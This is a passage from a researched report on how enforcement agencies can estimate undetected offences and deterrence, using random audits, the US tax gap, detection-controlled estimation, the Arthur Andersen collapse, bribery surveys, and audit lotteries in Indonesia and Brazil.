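| Weight cases by harm or by the hours they normally need | Choosing easy cases | Somebody must set the weights, and staff may exaggerate how serious a case is |
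| Count offenders once, however many proceedings they face | Splitting cases | Useful follow-up work gets less credit |
| Use a three-year average | Year-end bunching | A real decline takes longer to appear |
| Fix the target for several years in advance | Holding back | The target may be far too easy or too hard by the end |
| Report guilty pleas separately and review a sample of them | Pressure to plead | Lawyers outside the agency must read the files |
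| Review a sample of cases the agency declined | Dropping hard cases | Reviewers see confidential files on people whom nobody has charged |

Most of these remedies need an auditor, and it matters whom the auditor reports to. A minister who announced a target will usually be pleased to hear that the agency has met it, and may not want to question the report. Bevan and Hood compare this reluctance to Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye, and they describe Soviet supervisors who ignored or encouraged false reports because the same figures decided their own success. An auditor who reports to the legislature has less reason to ignore false figures, but the legislature then has to pay for audits that may show its own spending achieved less than hoped.

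## Estimating how many offences go undetected

Rechecking an agency's files can correct its case count, but calculating a detection rate also requires an estimate of the offences that nobody discovered. The most direct way to get that estimate is to inspect people or firms chosen at random.

### Random audits

Regulators cannot estimate undetected offences from ordinary inspections, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. If they find breaches at half the firms they visit, the share among the firms they don't visit could be 40% or 2%. A random audit avoids this problem by selecting firms by chance.

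1. The regulator writes down what counts as a breach, so that every inspector applies the same test.
2. It picks 200 of the 2,000 firms by lot and inspects them thoroughly. It finds 30 in breach, or 15%.
3. It applies that share to the whole list, which gives about 300 firms in breach.
4. It calculates the margin of error. The Wilson formula, which also gives the interval for a conviction rate, puts the share between 11% and 21%, or roughly 200 to 400 firms.
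5. It counts the firms that ordinary enforcement caught breaking the same rule. If there were 45, the detection rate is 45 ÷ 300, or about 15%, with a range of 11% to 23%.

The two 15% figures match only by coincidence. As with a conviction rate, the numerator and denominator of the detection rate must count the same unit. If that unit is the firm, a firm with three breaches counts once in each. The period also matters, because a single visit shows only which firms are in breach that day. If breaches come and go, many more firms will break the rule at some time during the year.

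The regulator's inspectors will also miss some breaches. If they miss a quarter, the sample contains 40 firms in breach, not just the 30 they found. That is 20% of the sample, which suggests about 400 firms in breach overall (roughly 270 to 530). The detection rate then drops to about 11% (8% to 17%).

The regulator can estimate how much its inspectors miss by sending a second team to the same 200 firms without telling it what the first team found. Suppose the second team finds 32 firms in breach, and the first team had caught 24 of them. The first team therefore catches about 75% of firms in breach. This works only if a breach missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. Some breaches are hard for anyone to spot, so both teams will tend to miss them and the true number will be higher than the estimate. A firm may also fix a breach between the visits.

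Two studies of restaurant hygiene inspections in Florida by Jin and Lee suggest that inspectors often miss violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 things to check, which implies that they had been missing at least about a tenth of what they could have found. *A Tale of Repetition* found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. Jin and Lee attribute this partly to inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit, and partly to restaurants learning what their usual inspector cares about.

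Random audits can look wasteful, since 170 of the 200 visits found nothing. They also measure small changes badly. If next year's 200 visits found 22 firms in breach instead of 30, chance alone could explain the drop. If the visits found no breaches, as many as 1.5% of all firms, or about 30, could still be breaking the rule.

### The US tax gap

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, runs the most complete system of this kind. It started its National Research Program in 2001 and drew about 46,000 returns at random for the first round, according to Accounting Today's *National research program provides tax gap measure*. It took extra returns from people with high incomes, who are few but owe a great deal. Statisticians correct for this by giving each of those returns less weight in the national total.

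The audits are used to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people legally owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. Johnson, who set up the research programme that the IRS now uses, gives the newest figures, for tax year 2022, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

| Tax year 2022 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Tax understated on returns filed on time | 539 |
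| Tax reported but not paid on time | 94 |
| Tax owed by people who did not file on time | 63 |
| Gross tax gap | 696 |
| Paid late or collected by enforcement | 90 |
| Net tax gap | 606 |

The gross tax gap, which is the tax not paid on time, is about 15% of all the tax owed. The IRS already knows who owes $94 billion of it, so the hidden part is about $600 billion. Audits also show that taxpayers misreport 1% of their wages, because employers send the IRS the same figures. They misreport about 55% of income that the IRS gets little or no information about from anyone else, such as some income from sole trading and farming.

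The IRS projected the 2022 figures from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusting for later filing patterns. It reported that the share of tax paid voluntarily and on time had not changed, and that the tax gap had grown by about 27% since 2017-2019, in line with the tax owed. The unchanged share is weak evidence that people were as honest as before, because the projections largely assume that they behaved as they had in 2014 to 2016.

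Coverage is also uneven. An IRS methods paper notes that the agency's audit data for large corporations were not yet complete enough. *TIGTA Recommends IRS Revamp Its Tax Gap Calculations*, in Tax Notes, reports that the inspector general who oversees the IRS wanted separate estimates for offshore evasion and the informal economy.

The tax gap also includes honest mistakes, so it is the wrong denominator for a count of fraud convictions. *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates the annual loss from fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion, or about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. GAO got this range by simulating the total many times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities from plausible ranges. Frank Bisignano, who runs the IRS, objected that GAO had counted ordinary errors as fraud, according to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion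 annually, GAO finds*.

The IRS was due to publish its next tax gap estimate in autumn 2025. In mid-November 2026 the 2022 figure was still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Bisignano has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing the method.

The delay matters because the agency has shrunk. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS has lost almost 10,000 audit and collection staff since fiscal 2024, and that audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, 35% less than the year before. Total tax payments rose 4.2%. Neither figure shows whether people cheated more, because audit revenue falls when there are fewer auditors and tax payments rise when the economy grows. A tax gap estimate from new random audits could help settle the question, but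 those audits also need staff.

Even random audits miss a great deal. According to GAO, correcting for what auditors overlook raises the estimate of individuals' unreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and the IRS has not analysed why. Nearly half of the higher estimate comes from this statistical correction.

### Separating the offenders from the inspectors who miss them

The IRS makes that correction with a method called detection-controlled estimation. An IRS technical paper traces its use from the estimates for 2001 to those for 2014-2016. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed the method because an inspection record that reports nothing wrong looks the same whether the firm obeyed the rules or the inspector missed something.

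One method of estimating undetected offences uses, in its simplest version, one equation for whether someone breaks a rule and another for whether they are caught. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied it to records of more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

The violation equation gives each plant a score, which is a weighted sum of the plant's known characteristics plus a random term for everything the data leave out. These characteristics might include the plant's age and its owner's record. If the score is above zero, the plant breaks the rule.

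The detection equation does the same for the inspection. Its characteristics might include who the inspector was and how complex the site is. If this score is above zero, the inspector finds the violation, provided that there is one. Putting the two together gives

chance of a recorded violation = chance of a violation × chance of detecting it

chance of a clean report = 1 − chance of a recorded violation

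A computer then searches for the weights that make the actual pattern of clean and adverse reports most probable. It uses them to estimate each inspector's detection rate and the chance that each plant broke the rules. Feinstein used his models to rank plants by their tendency to violate, compare inspectors, and study whether undetected violations were linked to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

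The chance that a plant breaks the rules and the chance that an inspector detects it are hard to estimate separately because the data show only their product. Suppose a commission randomly assigns plants to two inspectors. Alice records violations at 30% of her plants and Ben at 15%. Their plants should be similar on average, so Ben detects violations half as often as Alice. But if Alice misses nothing, 30% of plants are breaking the rules, and if she finds 60% of violations, the true figure is 50%. Adding more inspectors would show how their detection rates compare, but not how many plants are breaking the rules.

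Researchers can fix the level by assuming that the best inspector misses almost nothing. Otherwise they depend on the assumed shape of the random terms, usually a bell curve, which nobody can check directly because the missed violations are not in the data. They also have to assume that some characteristics affect only one equation, for instance that the inspector's identity affects detection but not whether the plant breaks the rules. The Florida restaurants that adapted to their usual inspector would violate that assumption. If managers send their best inspectors to the worst plants, researchers may also mistake bad plants for good inspectors or the reverse.

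The simplest version also treats detection as all or nothing, but a tax examiner may find only $3,000 of a hidden $10,000. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, therefore let each examiner find any fraction of the evasion on a return. He assumed that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. In one version, he allowed the random terms in the evasion and detection equations to be correlated, as they would be if people who evade more are also better at hiding it.

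Feinstein used IRS random audits for 1982 and 1985 to estimate separate detection rates for the 43 examiners in each year who had handled at least 15 of the cases. The rates varied considerably and averaged about 50%, but he warned that their absolute levels should be treated with caution because the equations for evasion and detection cannot always be separated. For 1982, he calculated that $1.94 had been evaded for every dollar the audits uncovered, with a 90% interval from about $1.52 to $2.36. GAO's figures imply a similar multiplier of about 1.9 (278 divided by 145), but this is not independent confirmation because the IRS correction derives from Feinstein's method.

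### What came out when Arthur Andersen collapsed

Random audits are a poor way to find accounting fraud in large companies. A thorough investigation of one multinational can take years, and each company already has an auditor who is supposed to notice false accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, instead studied a period when many companies suddenly faced much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

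Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and about a fifth of large listed American companies had to find a new auditor. The new auditors looked for fraud at these companies because they wanted to avoid another Enron, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar scandals. If this scrutiny uncovered more fraud at Andersen's former clients than was found at other companies, the difference can be used to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

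Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to fall, so the companies could not have behaved better in anticipation. The estimate is

share normally detected = rate of fraud revealed at other companies ÷ rate revealed at former Andersen clients

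Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, are an example. Dyck and colleagues left out those that corrected simple clerical errors. Their results imply that 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%) had to restate, compared with 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 34%.

| Measure of misconduct | Share normally detected |
|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 29% |
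| Restatements, without clerical errors | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 52% |

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* puts its best estimate of the share of frauds detected at 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate pools the paper's first two measures of fraud, because new auditors were better placed to find false accounts than, say, a secret price-fixing deal. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing that figure by 0.33 gives the paper's main result, that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in any year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

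The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had been 50% more likely to commit fraud, the share normally detected would be 50% instead of 33%. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found that Andersen's clients were no worse on any of them. They also compared frauds revealed in 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between Andersen's former clients and other companies.

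"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" assumes that every fraud at Arthur Andersen's former clients was discovered, which is unlikely. If some stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is lower than a third and fraud is more common than estimated.

The estimate for fraud that auditors exposed is fragile because it depends on very few cases. The published results imply seven at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, the detected share rose from 29% to 59%, which implies that four of the seven frauds were in that sector. Telecoms shares had recently crashed, so the excess among former Andersen clients may have come partly from the industry. The estimate based on restatements hardly changed and is the more robust of the two.

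The cases are also allegations, since the companies settled the lawsuits and no court established that anyone intended to deceive. New auditors who had just watched a rival collapse may have insisted on correcting doubtful entries that they would have accepted elsewhere, so part of the difference may reflect stricter auditing rather than better detection.

Estimates from other methods vary widely, mainly because they define misconduct differently. Dyck and colleagues cite one model, based on suspicious patterns in company accounts, that suggests 18% of firms manipulate them each year. Another infers manipulation from chief executives' incentives and suggests that 73% of chief executives do it and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. The Andersen figure is a reasonable guide to how much fraud was hidden around 2001. It can't serve as an annual denominator for the SEC's cases, because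 Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002 and the collapse can't be repeated to produce new estimates.

### Asking people about bribes

A bribe may leave no evidence for an inspector to find, so researchers ask people about bribes in confidence. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime and Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics did this on a large scale for *Corruption in Nigeria* (2017). Of adults who had dealt with a public official in the previous year, 32.3% had paid a bribe or been asked for one. The survey results implied about 82 million bribes in a year, and only 3.7% of people who paid one reported it to an official body.

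Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission announced 4,111 convictions in 2024. Even if all of them had concerned bribes like these, there would have been about one conviction for every 20,000 bribes in the survey year.

Surveys can undercount bribes because people who fear trouble may deny having paid them. Interviewers for the World Bank's business surveys reduce this risk by asking what firms "like this one" typically pay, but a manager may then repeat rumours.

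Another approach hides individual answers in random noise. Each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" after a one, says "no" after a six and otherwise answers truthfully. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the average is still informative. One-sixth of people say "yes" because of the die and two-thirds answer the question, so if 30% say "yes" overall, the estimated share who paid a bribe is

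(0.30 − 1/6) ÷ 2/3 = 0.20

Because of the noise, the survey needs about three times as many people to be as precise as a direct question. Some people also say "no" whatever the die shows. Aart Kraay and Peter Murrell used this behaviour in *Misunderestimating Corruption* (2016) to estimate how many respondents in ten countries were holding back. Their adjusted rates of corruption were often much higher than the rates based on direct answers.

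Surveys can overcount recent bribes because people asked about the past 12 months sometimes include one from two years ago. The rate also depends on the denominator. If 32% of people who met an official faced a bribe but only half of adults met an official, the rate among all adults is 16%. Bribery can seem to fall among the whole population simply because people have stopped using a public clinic. It can seem to rise if an anti-corruption campaign teaches people to call a customary gift a bribe.

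Household surveys also cover mainly small payments that officials demand. A contractor who bribed an official to win a government contract has much more reason to hide it than a driver who paid a policeman to get through a checkpoint, and a random sample of households is unlikely to include many such contractors. Perception indices cover high-level corruption, but they record opinions about it, so they cannot be used to count offences.

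Researchers can sometimes watch bribes change hands. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009), Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron sent observers on 304 truck journeys to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. The observers recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station staff. Observation avoids the false answers and faulty memories that can distort surveys, but it works only where officials take money in front of strangers.

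### Matching the method to the offence

Where there are many small potential offenders, such as restaurants, shops or individual taxpayers, random audits are the best choice, with a second team revisiting some of the sites. An agency that cannot afford random audits but has years of ordinary inspection records could try detection-controlled estimation, provided it knows which inspector made each visit and assigned inspectors more or less at random.

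Sampling works badly when a regulator supervises only a few large firms. Suppose it supervises 40 large banks, inspects 10 at random and finds no breaches. At the 95% confidence level, as many as nine of the 40 could still be in breach. Inspecting all 40 over several years would work better, and the main uncertainty would then be how much the inspectors miss. Sudden scrutiny of only some firms can help to estimate how much they miss, as Andersen's collapse did. A leak of one bank's client records might offer a similar comparison, if its clients were otherwise like those of other banks.

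Surveys are suited to estimating the small bribes that officials extract from the public, and questions that protect the respondent justify the larger sample they require. Large bribes for contracts are the hardest to estimate. An investigator can compare what a ministry paid for standard goods with what other buyers paid, but waste and bad bargaining also raise the price. For these offences an agency should publish its case count without a detection rate, because a rate taken from a household survey would apply to small bribes.

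## Estimating how much offending is deterred

Researchers can use random audits and surveys to estimate the number of undetected offences, but these methods can't count offences that people considered and decided against. To estimate deterrence, researchers have to compare what people did with what they would have done under weaker enforcement. Most start from a simple theory of how people choose.

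### When an offence is worth the risk

The American economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people weigh up a crime much as they weigh up any other risky choice. In its simplest form, somebody offends if

gain > chance of punishment × size of punishment

In an invented example, a supplier offers a hospital's purchasing manager a £50,000 bribe. If convicted, she would lose her job, pay a fine and perhaps go to prison, and she would pay £400,000 to avoid all that. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected punishment is £40,000 and she takes the bribe. At 15% it is £60,000 and she refuses. She would be indifferent at 12.5%, or at about 11% if the court would also confiscate the bribe, because she would then keep the money only if she escaped punishment.

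The chance of punishment is the detection rate multiplied by the share of detected offenders who are charged and by the conviction rate. If those are 20%, 70% and 90%, the chance is 12.6%, which we assume is just enough to deter a potential offender. Raising the conviction rate to 99% would increase the chance to 13.9%, while doubling the detection rate would increase it to 25.2%. An agency that already wins most of its trials can therefore add little deterrence by winning the rest.

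In this version of the theory, a small chance of a harsh punishment deters as well as a large chance of a mild one. Criminologists generally doubt this, because people seem to respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to a few extra years in prison.

The manager also doesn't know the true chance of being caught, so she acts on the one she believes. If the true chance is 15% but she thinks it is 5%, she expects a punishment of only £20,000 and takes the bribe. An agency can therefore get better at catching people for years without deterring any more of them, if nobody notices the improvement. It can also deter more people than its staff could catch, as long as those people don't know how few investigators it has.

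### Why cases and crime are hard to compare over time

Checking whether crime falls when an agency brings more cases can give a misleading estimate of deterrence, because more crime also leads to more cases. Suppose that 1,000 people commit a fraud in one year and 5% of them are charged, which gives 50 cases. A recession would raise the number of frauds to 1,600 the next year, but the agency hires more investigators and doubles the chance of a charge to 10%, which deters 400 frauds. There are now 1,200 frauds and 120 cases. Cases have risen by 140% and fraud by 20%, so someone comparing the two may decide that enforcement doesn't work, although the extra enforcement prevented a quarter of the frauds that would have happened.

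Measuring enforcement by cases per offence instead of the number of cases creates a different error. If there are 1,000 frauds and 50 cases every year, but one year the police record only 800 of the frauds, fraud appears to fall by 20% and the chance of a charge appears to rise from 5% to 6.25%, though neither has changed. Poor recording alone can therefore make enforcement look effective.

Researchers avoid both problems by studying cases where enforcement changed for a reason unrelated to the amount of crime. A lottery is the clearest example.

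### Village roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomized experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the national audit agency. After the government had approved the villages' budgets but before they bought any materials, officials told the villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that auditors would certainly come. Olken randomized by subdistrict because village officials talk to each other, and a village that expected no audit might have become more careful if auditors were coming to a nearby village.

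Engineers working for the study measured theft separately from the auditors. They dug ten small holes in each road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, and compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages that expected no special audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. That is a fall of 8.5 percentage points, or roughly 30%. Other ways of calculating the fall put it between 4.8 and 9.1 points, and the smallest of these estimates could be due to chance.

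The deterrent effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. During construction, auditors visited one village in each of the chosen subdistricts to show that they were serious, and those villages did no better than the ones still waiting for an audit.

Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so it is less obvious what the villagers had to fear. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, which could embarrass a village head or lose him an election. They found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were poor paperwork, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger, which does not prove theft. Olken thinks this helps to explain why almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. In Becker's terms, the chance of an audit rose to 100% but the chance of punishment rose much less.

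Some of the corruption may also have changed form. Auditors didn't check who had worked on the road, and in the audited villages relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. Only 30% of all households had any such work. The relatives may have been workers he trusted, but Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

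The experiment also lasted only one round of projects. Auditors who return every year may get to know the officials well enough to take bribes from them.

Olken also tested a cheaper kind of monitoring, inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. On average this made little difference. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the villagers' involvement did reduce missing spending where no audit was due, but not where one was. If that is right, an agency that expands into a place where local people already keep watch may gain less than it expects, because those people stop watching.

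### Brazil's audit lotteries

Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams to check how they had spent federal money. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities audited for the first time with those audited before, using the rounds from 2006 to 2013. Chance alone determined which group a municipality was in. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly filled-in forms.

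Mayors didn't know their odds of being audited, because the agency held seven lotteries in some years and one in others, depending on the federal budget. Avis and colleagues think an audit persuaded mayors that audits were more common than they had supposed. A mayor who knew the odds would have had little reason to change after an audit, since his chance of another was no higher than anyone else's.

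The best evidence for this comes from neighbouring municipalities. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television, but had no detectable effect where there were no local media. In 2010 the mayor of Satubinha was arrested after auditors found that he had diverted money from 23 contracts. Avis and colleagues cite a political blog's report that the mayor of neighbouring São Bento was seen leaving in a small plane on the day the radio announced the arrest.

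The 8% estimate is probably too low because news of audits also reached municipalities in the comparison group. Avis and colleagues estimate that the programme cut corruption by about 355,000 reais a year in each municipality, or 567,000 when they include the effect on neighbouring municipalities.

Their measure is the number of irregularities that auditors found, so mayors who had learned to hide corruption better would look honest. They tested for this in several ways. After an audit, the mix of embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices stayed the same, and mayors did not move money out of the areas with the most corruption. These results make it less likely that mayors were hiding corruption better, but don't rule it out.

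*Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) measures the effect of raising the chance of an audit. In May 2009 the audit agency randomly selected 120 municipalities, published their names and wrote to their mayors, telling them it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. This raised their chance of being audited over that year from about 5% to 25%. When the auditors came, the share of purchases with signs of corruption was about 15 percentage points lower than in municipalities with the usual audit risk, and the share of audited money involved was about 10 points lower. Most of the improvement was in purchases where officials could limit who was allowed to bid. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with and did not change.

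The higher risk of an audit did not improve two other services either. Patients in the high-risk municipalities were as likely as those elsewhere to find the doctor absent or the health post shut. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. An official who rigs a contract can go to prison, but a health worker who stays at home can at most lose her job. A contract also leaves documents behind, whereas the staff of a health post can deny that it was closed. Because punishment is so unlikely, a higher chance of an audit deters almost no absence. In the programme of cash benefits for poor families, there was little fraud to deter, perhaps because neighbours can see how many children a family has and roughly what it earns.

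The comparison involves only 30 audited municipalities in the high-risk group and at most 90 in the other. The extra risk lasted just a year, so officials may have waited for it to pass. They may also have stolen from non-federal money instead. Zamboni and Litschig had no data to check either possibility. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, found that Brazilian mayors who faced a higher chance of an audit requested less money for infrastructure, so the public may have lost some projects worth building.

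### Inspections and press releases in American workplaces

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California chose at random for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs, with no sign of lower sales or employment. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, the researchers thought that random inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion.

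It isn't certain how much of this was deterrence. An inspector who points out an unguarded machine may prevent an injury even if the firm doesn't fear a penalty. The study also measured only specific deterrence, the effect on those the authorities have dealt with, and not general deterrence, the effect on everyone else. The 409 comparison firms knew that an inspector might visit them too. If that made them safer, the comparison would miss the improvement and could understate what the inspectorate achieves.

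The same three researchers later ran a larger trial of a federal programme. The programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In 2023 the researchers reported that an inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9%. They also calculated that the inspectorate could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Choosing workplaces at random lets researchers measure what inspections achieve, but it uses up visits that could have prevented more injuries elsewhere.

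General deterrence needs a different comparison. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever it fined an employer $40,000 or more. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, it sent these to local news outlets and trade publications. A factory fined $39,000 is much like one fined $41,000, but only the larger fine got a press release. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to see what happened at other workplaces when a violator's name became public.

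JLC's *Study*, a report in the building trade press, says compliance at other workplaces improved by 73%, and injuries fell as well. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release did.

That number is striking partly because it compares general deterrence, and a single inspection that nobody hears about produces very little of it. OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, because it can only publicise violations that inspectors have found. The comparison also applies only to fines near $40,000, and it depends on officials not having adjusted fines to fall on one side of that threshold to avoid or attract publicity.

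The effect may be weaker today. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers acted to avoid costly reactions from their workers, which are more likely where unions are strong and local newspapers report the news. Unions and local newspapers are both in decline, according to an American Economic Association summary of his work.

### Cartels that never formed

Cartels are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out customers. No competition authority can choose at random which cartels to pursue, but many want to show that they prevent more harm by deterring cartels than by breaking them up. The harm prevented by breaking up a cartel is fairly easy to estimate. The OECD suggests assuming, when there is no better information, that the cartel raised prices by 10% and would have lasted another three years. On those assumptions, breaking up a cartel with sales of £100 million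 a year would save its customers £30 million.

To estimate how many cartels it deterred, an authority can multiply the number of cases it detected by the number of cartels it thinks each case prevented. Some multipliers come from surveys. In 2007 Deloitte, working for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, asked companies and competition lawyers how often firms had dropped or changed a plan because of competition law. The lawyers' answers implied that the Office deterred five cartels for each one it dealt with, and the companies' answers implied 16. The consultancy London Economics repeated the survey in 2011 and got 28.

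Such surveys have several weaknesses. Companies like to say that they obey the law, while lawyers hear only from clients cautious enough to ask. Some of the abandoned plans would have failed anyway, and a plan that a firm altered may still have done some harm. The Office also decided so few cartel cases that one or two more would have changed the multiplier a lot. If firms dropped 80 cartels, the multiplier is 16 if the Office decided five cases, but 10 if it decided eight.

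A better approach is to look at what firms did when cartels were legal, as they once were in many countries. *Quantifying the Deterrent Effect of Anticartel Enforcement* (Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, 2018) uses evidence from legal cartels to approximate how much harm there would be without enforcement. Its best estimate is that competition law deters two-thirds of that harm. On more cautious assumptions, it deters at least half, or seven times as much harm as authorities detect.

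The seven depends on how many of the remaining cartels the authorities catch:

multiplier = share of harm deterred ÷ (share not deterred × share of that detected)

If half the harm is deterred, a multiplier of seven implies that authorities detect about a seventh of the rest. The table shows how the multiplier changes with the share of harm deterred and the detection rate.

| Share of potential harm deterred | 10% of the rest detected | 15% detected | 25% detected |
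|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Four-fifths | 40 | 27 | 16 |

Nobody observes either quantity directly, and ordinary disagreements about them produce estimates from 4 to 40. The surveys' figures of 5, 16 and 28 all fall within that range.

The table also shows why a high multiplier isn't evidence of success. From left to right, the authority catches a larger share of cartels and its multiplier falls. An authority that caught almost no cartels, in a country where firms obeyed the law out of habit, would have a very high multiplier. The multiplier is also an average, like the SEC's fines per dollar spent, so a multiplier of 13 doesn't mean that one more case will prevent another 13 cartels. An authority that credits each new case with 13 deterred cartels is only multiplying its case count, and the result has the same faults as the count itself.

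Legal cartels are also an imperfect guide. Many operated decades ago, often in heavy industry, and they had no need to hide, so they may have charged higher prices than secret cartels could today.

Bos, Davies and colleagues, in *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, tested for deterrence by comparing illegal cartels with legal ones, without estimating a multiplier. If enforcement is effective, fewer illegal cartels should have low overcharges, the amounts by which cartels raise prices, because cartels that would gain little won't be worth the risk. Fewer should have high overcharges too, because cartels that do form should hold their prices down to avoid attention or reduce the penalty. Illegal cartels did have fewer overcharges at both ends. Bos and colleagues call this the first tentative confirmation that enforcement deters cartels. It fits Becker's condition well, but they could only study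 illegal cartels that had been discovered, and undiscovered ones may have different prices.

A count of deterred cartels can miss part of the effect of enforcement. Armoogum, Davies and Mariuzzo (2017), in *Cartel enforcement and deterrence over the life of a Competition Authority*, distinguish deterrence that makes cartels less frequent from deterrence that changes which kinds of cartel remain. If an authority's enforcement led every cartel to halve its overcharge, customers would benefit greatly, but the number of cartels would not fall.

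### Do audits, publicity and convictions work the same way?

Becker's condition has a single term for punishment, but people seem to fear different things in different places. Village heads in Java apparently feared the voters, since the promise of an audit had its largest effect on those who faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6% of the money went missing in their villages. American firms seem to have worried more about their workers than about the fine, since a publicised fine changed behaviour at firms that had paid nothing.

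In Brazil the law seems to have mattered more. Previously audited municipalities were about 20% more likely to face a police operation or see a mayor convicted of misconduct. The increase was mostly in places with their own court. Mayors in their last permitted term, who could not run for re-election, seemed to respond to audits about as much as the others, though the estimates are imprecise. Using a mathematical model of mayors and voters, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to the fear of legal consequences. The model counts damage to a mayor's reputation outside elections among these consequences, so the 72% doesn't measure the effect of convictions. The estimate also relies on assumptions about how mayors learn from audits.

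None of these researchers assigned convictions at random, and it would be hard to do so ethically. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2023), by Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey, comes closest. It examines minor offences in the Boston area, where chance more or less determined which prosecutor handled a case, and some prosecutors were more lenient than others. Defendants whom a lenient prosecutor let go were 53% less likely to face a new criminal complaint within two years than similar defendants whom a stricter one prosecuted. Prosecution seems to have made these people more likely to reoffend, perhaps because a criminal record makes it hard to find work. The study did not test whether their prosecution deterred others, and company directors may react quite differently from people accused of petty theft.

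The evidence that convictions deter fraud and corruption is still mostly indirect. The Brazilian results suggest that audits work better when a serious penalty could follow, and a country that never convicted anyone would find it hard to keep that threat credible. But a conviction often comes years after the crime, and many of the people it should deter never hear of it. The villages in Java, by contrast, had their auditors' findings within about a year of starting work.

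An agency can find out cheaply whether its convictions change how people see the risk of being caught. Before and after a big trial, it could ask a random sample of purchasing officers, in confidence, how likely they think it is that someone in their job who took a bribe would be caught. If their estimates don't change, the conviction probably hasn't deterred many of them. Higher estimates wouldn't be enough to show deterrence, because people may say they think the risk is higher and still behave as before.

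### What a small agency can do

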